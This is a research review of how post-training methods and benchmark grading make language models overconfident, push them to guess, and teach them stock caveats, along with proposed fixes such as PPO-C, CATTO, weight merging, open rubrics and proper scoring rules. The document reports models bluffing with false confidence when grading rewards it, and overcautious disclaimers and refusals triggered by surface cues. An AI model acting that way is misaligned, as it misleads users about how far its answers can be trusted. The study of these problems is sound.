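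Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Each model then favoured direct answers when it could identify the right one, and hedged answers when it could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar change worked less reliably for confidence labels ("low", "medium" or "high"). At full strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The team did not train an assistant with the modified models.

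### From the reward model to the assistant

Leng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had already learned from example replies. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and then asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The results were mixed, although the researchers write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. For Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, often because accuracy rose. For Mistral 7B, ECE rose in 8 of 12, but never by more than 0.02.

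A variant of the training gives better evidence. Ordinary PPO included no prompts requesting the model's confidence, so the reward model had no confidence scores to judge. In the variant, some prompts requested a score, and the unmodified reward model rated it together with the answer. Llama 3 8B had a higher ECE after this variant than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, its accuracy and ECE imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 94% to nearly 100%, although only 77% of its answers were right. AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

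Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores attached. The model learns to reward high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. Before retraining, it rewarded high confidence over low on 94% of the rejected answers in the test. Afterwards it did so on 38%.

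The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. Software removes the stated confidence from the reply, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the answer by itself, and compares it with the running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the assistant receives

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 3 then receives a reward of 4.6 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 10%. An answer that scores −1 receives −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%.

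On CommonsenseQA, ECE for Llama 3 8B was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C. Neither correction improved AUROC, so stated confidence moved closer to the model's overall accuracy but was no more useful for judging which answers to trust. Both methods treat a high reward score as a sign that an answer is right, but raters often miss errors. PPO-C's reward is also linear in $s$, so when an answer's expected score is above average, the assistant maximizes its reward by claiming 100% confidence, even if its own estimate is 70%.

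### Preference collapse

Preference training can also distort the probabilities behind a model's words. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A model that reflected their views would divide its probability between the two in the same proportion. Xiao and colleagues describe how training tends to overshoot, so that

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(A)+\pi(B)} > \Pr(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B),$$

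where $\pi$ is the model's probability for each answer. This is *preference collapse*. In the extreme case, the model almost always gives answer A, and the 30% of raters who disagreed have no influence.

The training formula helps explain why. If the data record only one winner for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, and nothing stops the training at 70%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, uses a similar formula. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO controls how probable the preferred answer is relative to the other one, but lets their absolute probabilities drift.

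Xiao and colleagues argue that preference training leads models to put nearly all their probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions, whether or not it is right. They tested four open models after preference training and found expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, between 0.142 and 0.201. Further training on 3,000 questions with the correct letters reduced this to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy.

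The success of this repair fits the collapse account but doesn't prove it, since training on correct answers could also fix overconfidence that has other causes. The team also chose models with especially poor calibration, passing over the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. That model's decent calibration suggests that the damage can be avoided or at least repaired.

### Which stage does the damage

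Post-training usually begins with example replies, and this stage may cause some of the miscalibration blamed on preference training. Parikh and colleagues measured a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model after this first stage and again after direct preference optimization (DPO). The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was already between 22% and 28% before DPO. DPO raised ECE by less than 2 percentage points on four of five question sets and lowered it on the fifth.

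*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) ran a related test on OLMo 2 at every stage of training. It asked models to produce random answers in stated proportions and measured how far the actual proportions were off, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example replies, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Mistral 7B also got worse in a similar way, without any reinforcement learning from human feedback. The test measures a different skill from calibration, but here too the loss began before preference training and continued after it.

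The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested post-trained models only as chat assistants, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

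### Merging models and CATTO

Post-training as a whole can make calibration much worse. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared base models with their released assistants in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.48. On the GPQA science questions, the average probability that Gemma 3 models assigned to their answers rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no comparable gain in accuracy.

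Their remedy is to blend the two models. A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights, and a simple merge takes a weighted average of each pair:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{assistant}}.$$

The main experiments used a variant that follows a curve between the two models. Neither version needs further training. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a merged model with $\lambda = 0.7$ answered 33.0% of questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the assistant. The merged model's ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the assistant.

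As the share of the base model grows, the merged model follows instructions less well and its output becomes more toxic. Only someone with access to both sets of weights can use the method. Merging repairs the probabilities the model gives its answers, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether it also improves the model's stated confidence.

CATTO, the method that Parikh and colleagues propose, tries to prevent the damage during preference training. It adds a penalty to DPO, which for each token is

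$$z(1-c) + (1-z)c,$$

where $c$ is the model's probability for its favourite token and $z$ is an estimate of the chance that this token is right. The estimate depends on how far the correct token is ahead of its strongest rival, or behind it. CATTO lowered ECE by between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points compared with DPO alone, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But ECE was still between 15% and 26%, and the tests covered only one small model on classification and multiple-choice tasks.

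The reasoning behind the penalty is also weaker than the results, so the case for CATTO rests on the measured improvement. If $z$ is 0.7, the penalty is 0.42 at a confidence of 70% but only 0.30 at 100%, so on its own it would push the model past calibration to certainty.

### How training can teach stock caveats

Other parts of post-training have the opposite effect. Developers penalise harmful statements, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and write rules for sensitive subjects such as medicine and law. These measures can teach a model to add the same caveat whether it is sure or not.

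Suppose a grader deducts 5 points for a wrong medical answer without a caveat, but only 0.05 points for any answer with one, right or wrong, because the caveat makes the reply slightly less appealing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, adding the caveat raises the expected score when $5(1-p) > 0.05$, or whenever $p$ is below 99%. The model should then add it to almost every medical answer. If a rule requires a disclaimer on every medical question, the model's confidence has no effect on whether it adds one.

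Refusal training can have a similar effect if the model learns to react to surface cues, such as a drug's name, instead of the danger. Raters may not correct this consistently. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they often disagree about refusals, whether the model declined for safety reasons or because it couldn't do the task.

Little direct evidence supports these mechanisms. A convincing test would be to train copies of one model with and without such penalties, then compare how often they add caveats when their confidence in an answer is the same.

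### Counting disclaimers

The best available count of disclaimers comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

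GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, included disclaimers in 26.3% of its answers. The rate was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Models from the same year could differ widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

The reported fall in disclaimers on medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, is less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images in 2025. Even if the other three models tested that year had attached none, the average would be about 10%.

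The differences between subjects suggest that the models did not add disclaimers based on how uncertain they were. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can be deadly. For images, models added more disclaimers to high-risk cases, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. That shows some sensitivity to risk, but the risk in a case does not determine how sure a model is about it. Sharma and colleagues did not compare disclaimers with the models' confidence in each answer.

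The researchers regard the decline in disclaimers as a safety problem, but cannot say what caused it because developers don't publish the relevant details. Users may have lost little if the disclaimers were the same on right and wrong answers. The decline is also weak evidence about hedging in general, since a model can drop "I am not a doctor" and still write "this is probably a migraine".

There is even less evidence that models hedge too much. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without requesting any expression of certainty, and only 5% of answers contained one. Later research cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. People in those situations may especially need to know the odds.

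### Many caveats and too much confidence

A model can add caveats to every reply and still be overconfident, because a caveat doesn't change the confidence it states in its answer. For example, an assistant might answer 100 medical questions, get 70 right, state 95% confidence every time, and end each reply with "I am not a doctor". Its ECE would be 0.25 and its AUROC 0.5, and deleting the disclaimers would change neither figure. Users may reject the 70 right answers if they take the disclaimers seriously, or act on the 30 wrong ones if they don't.

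Training can make an assistant hedge too little and too much in the same reply. If a reward model gives "I think the dose is 5 mg" a low score, the assistant learns to state the dose flatly, while a rule about medical advice leads it to add a disclaimer. The reply looks cautious, but the user can't tell that the assistant was unsure of the dose.

The five open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested show signs of this combination. Besides the factual questions, the researchers asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Telling the models that the user was a physician or a pharmacology researcher did not reduce their safety caveats. Yet the models gave three-quarters of their wrong factual answers without a hedge.

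The two results come from different questions, so they don't show both faults in a single reply. A developer could check for that by comparing how often caveats appear on right and wrong answers to questions from one subject.

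## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

For mathematics, code and factual questions, a developer can check a model's answers against an answer key instead of asking raters which answer they prefer, so the raters' taste for confident wording doesn't affect the grade. But the usual method, *right-or-wrong grading*, still rewards guessing, because it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

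If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. This is the threshold rule with no penalty for errors. On a test of 100 four-option questions, someone who knows nothing scores 25 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves more generally that, whatever a model believes about the question, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

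Right-or-wrong grading gives "It's Lima" and "I think it's Lima" the same mark, so it doesn't teach a model when to hedge.

### As a reward and as a yardstick

This grading reaches models first as a training reward. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer with reward $r_i$ then receives

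$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question, of which two are right, five are wrong and three are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer has an $A_i$ of +2 and each of the other eight has −0.5. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, all ten rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing, so it doesn't learn to abstain on questions beyond its ability. If each error lost a point in the first example, the average would be −0.3, and training would make "I don't know" more likely because its reward of 0 is above the average.

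Developers also use right-or-wrong grading to compare finished models. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had ranked second only because it declined more questions.

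Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks behind four well-known leaderboards to see how common the problem is. Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On WildBench, a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem gets 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but the researchers don't think this solves the problem. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence in each answer would have no calibration error, but a user who ignored the confidence figures would still be misled every time.

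### Facts that appear only once

The guessing starts earlier, in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make things up even if its training text contained no errors. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of birthday statements in new text will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model still gives a date for these people because it imitates text that gives one, and 364 of the 365 possible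 dates are wrong.

In the simplified setting of the proof, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share that state a fact found only once in the training data, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples, $s$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the error rate is at least 19%. With a million examples, that minimum drops to about 8%.

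The errors may fall on facts other than those that appear once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal learner that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses the rest. Its error rate is still close to $s$, because the number of facts seen once is a guide to how many it has not seen.

The last term, $\delta$, measures a narrow kind of miscalibration. It compares how much of the training text the model assigns a fairly high probability with how much of its own output it does. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because its output would not resemble the training text.

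Post-training could therefore remove these errors by shifting probability from guesses to "I don't know". But some guesses are right, so a model that stops guessing loses accuracy, and developers who select models on accuracy have a reason not to make the change. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why the errors survive post-training.

The argument about pretraining has firmer support than the one about later stages. Besides the proof, the paper cites experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between facts seen once and invented answers. That link doesn't explain every error, since models have also invented references even though most books and articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The argument about later stages rests on an analysis of incentives, and the paper documents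 no case of a developer rejecting a more honest model because it scored lower.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, in which the question states how errors and abstentions are scored. A prompt might state that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt instructs the model to guess, so a model that abstains when unsure in ordinary use loses no points on an accuracy test. The researchers want to add open rubrics to existing benchmarks. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues, a few extra tests of uncertainty won't help if the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

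Their experiment tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt a simple remedy for false answers. In this remedy, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it replies "I don't know". The researchers tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Each error rate is the model's accuracy minus its published score under a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

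| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. A modest penalty for errors would change that. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 10 percentage points of right answers and 19 points of wrong ones, so it raises the score once the penalty for an error is a little over half the credit for a right answer. A smaller penalty is enough for the other three models.

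The researchers then added the scoring to each question, expressing penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points as the equivalent credit for abstaining, which was 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. Where abstaining earned nothing, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. Under these conditions, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, by 1 or 2 points out of 100 with no penalty and by 3 to 12 points with a penalty of 1.

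Telling the models the stakes improved their scores even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.22 when it did. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stakes rose. The mostly smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested were less responsive and answered nearly every question whatever the penalty.

The models still answered far too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although under the scoring rule in the prompt, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

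### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep bluffing when it doesn't. Their experiment can't rule this out, because it measured how models respond to stated stakes and didn't train any model on them. They suggest that tests with hidden scoring could check whether a model judges the seriousness of an error for itself, but the test's designers would have to decide how bad each error is.

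An open rubric of this kind also grades every response as right, wrong or no answer, so "I would guess 1846" scores the same as "1846". Training a model on it would therefore not reward hedging, even for users who would rather have a marked guess than no answer. Kalai and colleagues chose the three categories for simplicity and would like to see tests that also account for how answers are worded.

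It is sometimes reasonable not to penalize wrong answers. If a programmer's test suite will catch a faulty patch within seconds, a wrong attempt does little harm and a model should try. SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks, grades software patches this way. The incentive to guess does more harm when it carries over to questions whose answers nobody will check.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

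Models that reason at length are usually trained on problems with definite answers, so their training seldom includes questions they should decline to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 sets of questions, including some with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. The comparison covers reasoning training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the drop came from right-or-wrong rewards.

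A better reward may not be enough if the training method distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast outcomes that are partly random, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made the forecasts overconfident, while two other such methods, including PPO, left the models well calibrated. The overconfidence arose because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and removing that step fixed the problem.

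A short calculation with the Brier score shows why. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%, some slightly higher and some slightly lower. If the event happens, the higher forecasts score better. If it doesn't, they score worse, by four times as much, because the Brier score punishes a forecast of 80% far more when it is wrong. For each percentage point of difference, the expected advantage of the higher forecasts is proportional to

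$$0.7 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 1.6 = -0.2,$$

so training should push the forecasts down towards 70%. But the rewards in the group are also four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, and the sum becomes $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$. The forecasts now move up. The result is the same for forecasts clustered around 90% or 99%, so training keeps pushing them towards certainty. The division has removed the extra cost of being confidently wrong, much as right-or-wrong grading does.

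Right-or-wrong rewards can still leave a model with useful information about its own answers. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a stronger model's correct solutions. Another wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's word probabilities along the way (*on-policy distillation*). The third used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They measured confidence by how concentrated each model's word probabilities were.

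| Training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy by majority vote | Accuracy by vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

Before reasoning, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail than about those it would solve. After reasoning, its confidence was the best of the three at identifying good solutions. The last column shows the results of taking many solutions to each problem, keeping the 10% with the highest confidence, and choosing an answer by vote among them. This substantially helped only the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

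A model like this should decide whether to abstain after working through a problem, when its confidence helps indicate whether its answer is right. Even then, its reward gives it no reason to abstain. The study tested one small model, only on mathematics, and measured confidence only through word probabilities, so stated confidence may behave differently.

### Benchmarks that subtract for errors

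Some widely used tests now penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the *net score* in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on tests and risks published with the model. The net score adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. They say rates of invented answers have fallen substantially since the early models, citing that card and OpenAI's for GPT-5.

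The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same scoring for its own benchmark. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain that an AI agent writes the factual questions from reliable sources and people then review them. Subjects include law, health, business and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first at the launch in November 2025, but even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

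Scores have risen a lot since then. In early November 2026, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (54), Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong.

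If both models kept the same answers, their scores under other penalties would be roughly as follows.

| Points lost per error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a user who can easily check the answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for one who can't. Gemini 4 Carbon takes the lead when the penalty for an error rises above about half a point. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if it were told that errors are penalized, so the last two rows show the risk of using its answers unchanged, not the best it could do.

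A model that answers more questions correctly is not always more likely to abstain on the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5's accuracy was 7 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's. But of the questions it did not answer correctly, Opus 5 gave a wrong answer to 50%, 14 points more than Opus 4.8.

There was a similar trade-off when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, according to September figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), which also imply that errors rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. These changes cancelled out in the score, as would happen if the newer model had started giving answers that it had a 50% chance of getting right. With a 1-point penalty for errors, such answers don't change the score on average, but they would matter to a patient asking about a drug.

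At least one major index of model intelligence includes a test that penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 among the nine tests in the company's headline index. The company also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document with a serious fabrication, even if the document meets every other requirement. That rule discourages fabrication, but it doesn't reward a model for saying which point it couldn't establish.

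### Declining what it knows

A measure that counts only errors has the opposite fault, because it rewards declining to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis board, at 1%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which include those it declined or answered in part. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect rate of 0%, but it would earn no points on the net score.

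Capable models also withhold right answers. In the Nature experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right by default and 46% when the prompt told it that abstaining earned nothing. By default, it had therefore failed to give right answers to at least 9% of the questions, or nearly 400 of them. It had declined about a third of the questions, and if it answered nearly all of those with the second prompt, about 27% of the extra answers were right. That rate is too low for the model to state those answers as fact, but high enough that some users would want them marked as guesses. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, so its guesses would be less useful.

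Heavy penalties during training could make this worse. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question and gives one right answer, seven wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If each error loses 1 point, the average reward is −0.6, so the right answer is 1.6 points above average and each "I don't know" is 0.6 above. If each error loses 9 points, the average is −6.2, so the right answer is 7.2 above and each "I don't know" is 6.2 above. Training then encourages each "I don't know" almost as strongly as the right answer, and there are twice as many of them. If the model ends up replying "I don't know" on all ten attempts, every reward is the same, and GRPO no longer pushes it towards the answer it once got right.

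## What proper scoring rules reward

Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so it gives an adviser no reason to report its confidence honestly. A developer who wants honest probabilities has to score the probabilities themselves, but some natural-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. Under a *proper scoring rule*, an adviser gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes.

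### Absolute error pays for exaggeration

The Brier score penalizes an adviser by the squared distance between its stated probability and the truth, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Without the squaring, an adviser could lower its average penalty by overstating its confidence. Suppose it believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 70%, the distance is 0.3 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, which averages 0.42. If it reports 100%, the distance is 0 or 1 and averages only 0.30. Squaring the distances changes the averages to 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the adviser does better by reporting what it believes.

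| Reported confidence (belief: 70%) | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a report of $q$, the average absolute error is $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$. This falls as $q$ rises, so the adviser should report 100%. The best report is also 100% for any other belief above 50%, and it is 0% for any belief below 50%. Over the hundred days of rain forecasts, the cocksure adviser would rank first on absolute error, at 0.14, and the candid one second, at 0.24.

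A reward equal to the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome has the same flaw. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected reward is 0.54 if she reports these probabilities and 0.70 if she claims that sun is certain.

Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives an even stranger case. Someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever colour comes up, a person who gives each colour a one-in-three chance has a total absolute error of 4/3. A person who gives each colour no chance has a total of only 1, even though one of the three must come up.

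### Why honesty is best under the Brier and log scores

Let $p$ be the adviser's belief and $q$ its report. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

by the same algebra that splits the Brier score into Murphy's terms. The adviser can't change the first part by choosing a different report. The second part is zero if $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so honesty is the only best policy.

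The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its expected value is $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. As *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does, you can find the best report by differentiating with respect to $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}.$$

This slope is positive when the report $q$ is below the belief $p$ and negative when $q$ is above $p$, so the expected score rises until $q$ reaches $p$ and then falls. An adviser that reports 100% scores minus infinity if the answer is wrong.

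Both rules are *strictly* proper, meaning that every dishonest report has a worse expected score than the honest one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that right-or-wrong grading of yes-or-no forecasts is proper in a weaker sense. It rewards an adviser for picking the more likely outcome, so honesty never lowers the expected score, but an adviser who believes 51% loses nothing by saying 99%.

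### Why information raises the score and bluffing does not

An adviser that honestly reports its belief $p$ has an expected Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0 at 100%. Proper scoring rules therefore reward sharpness (probabilities close to 0% or 100%) as well as honesty, but only when the sharpness comes from evidence.

In the rain example, the candid adviser, who sees the morning signs, has a Brier score of 0.12, against 0.21 for the adviser in the windowless room. Suppose the windowless adviser bluffs by saying 90% on 20 days picked at random and 15% on the other 80. These forecasts are as sharp as the candid adviser's, but as far as the windowless adviser knows, the chance of rain is 30% every day. The expected penalty therefore rises to $0.21 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.8 \times 0.15^2 = 0.30$. Bluffing worsens the score by 0.09, the same amount by which seeing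 the morning signs improves it.

The candid adviser scores better on average, but when a dry-looking day turns wet, its 15% chance of rain scores worse than the 30% given by the adviser without a window.

Every strictly proper rule rewards information like this. On a graph of expected score against the belief $p$, with higher scores better, each fixed report gives a straight line, because its expected score is $p$ times the score for one outcome plus $1-p$ times the score for the other. At every belief, an honest adviser gets the expected score on the highest line. The upper edge of these lines bends upwards, forming a *convex* curve. The average height of two points on such a curve is greater than the curve's height midway between them, so evidence that splits one belief into a higher and a lower one raises the expected score.

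Conversely, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the mathematician Leonard Savage showed that any strictly convex curve produces a strictly proper rule. The scores for a report come from the tangent to the curve at that report. The tangent's height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it doesn't. The gap between the curve and the tangent at the adviser's true belief is the expected loss from misreporting.

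### One user for every threshold

The penalty under a proper scoring rule adds up what users with different confidence thresholds lose by relying on the adviser.

A user with threshold $t$ relies on an answer if the adviser's stated confidence is at least $t$, and otherwise ignores it. In the points game described earlier, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. That loss grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, so *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rescales each user's points. Relying on a right answer then earns 1, relying on a wrong one earns −1, and ignoring the answer earns $2t-1$. The threshold stays the same, because relying on an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than $2t-1$ whenever $p$ is above $t$.

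Now spread the users' thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, and pay the adviser the average of their results. If it states confidence $p$, the users with thresholds up to $p$ rely on the answer and the others ignore it. When the answer is right, the adviser receives

$$p + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = p + (p - p^2) = 2p - p^2.$$

When the answer is wrong, it receives

$$-p + (p - p^2) = -p^2.$$

At 80% confidence, for example, the adviser earns 0.96 for a right answer and loses 0.64 for a wrong one.

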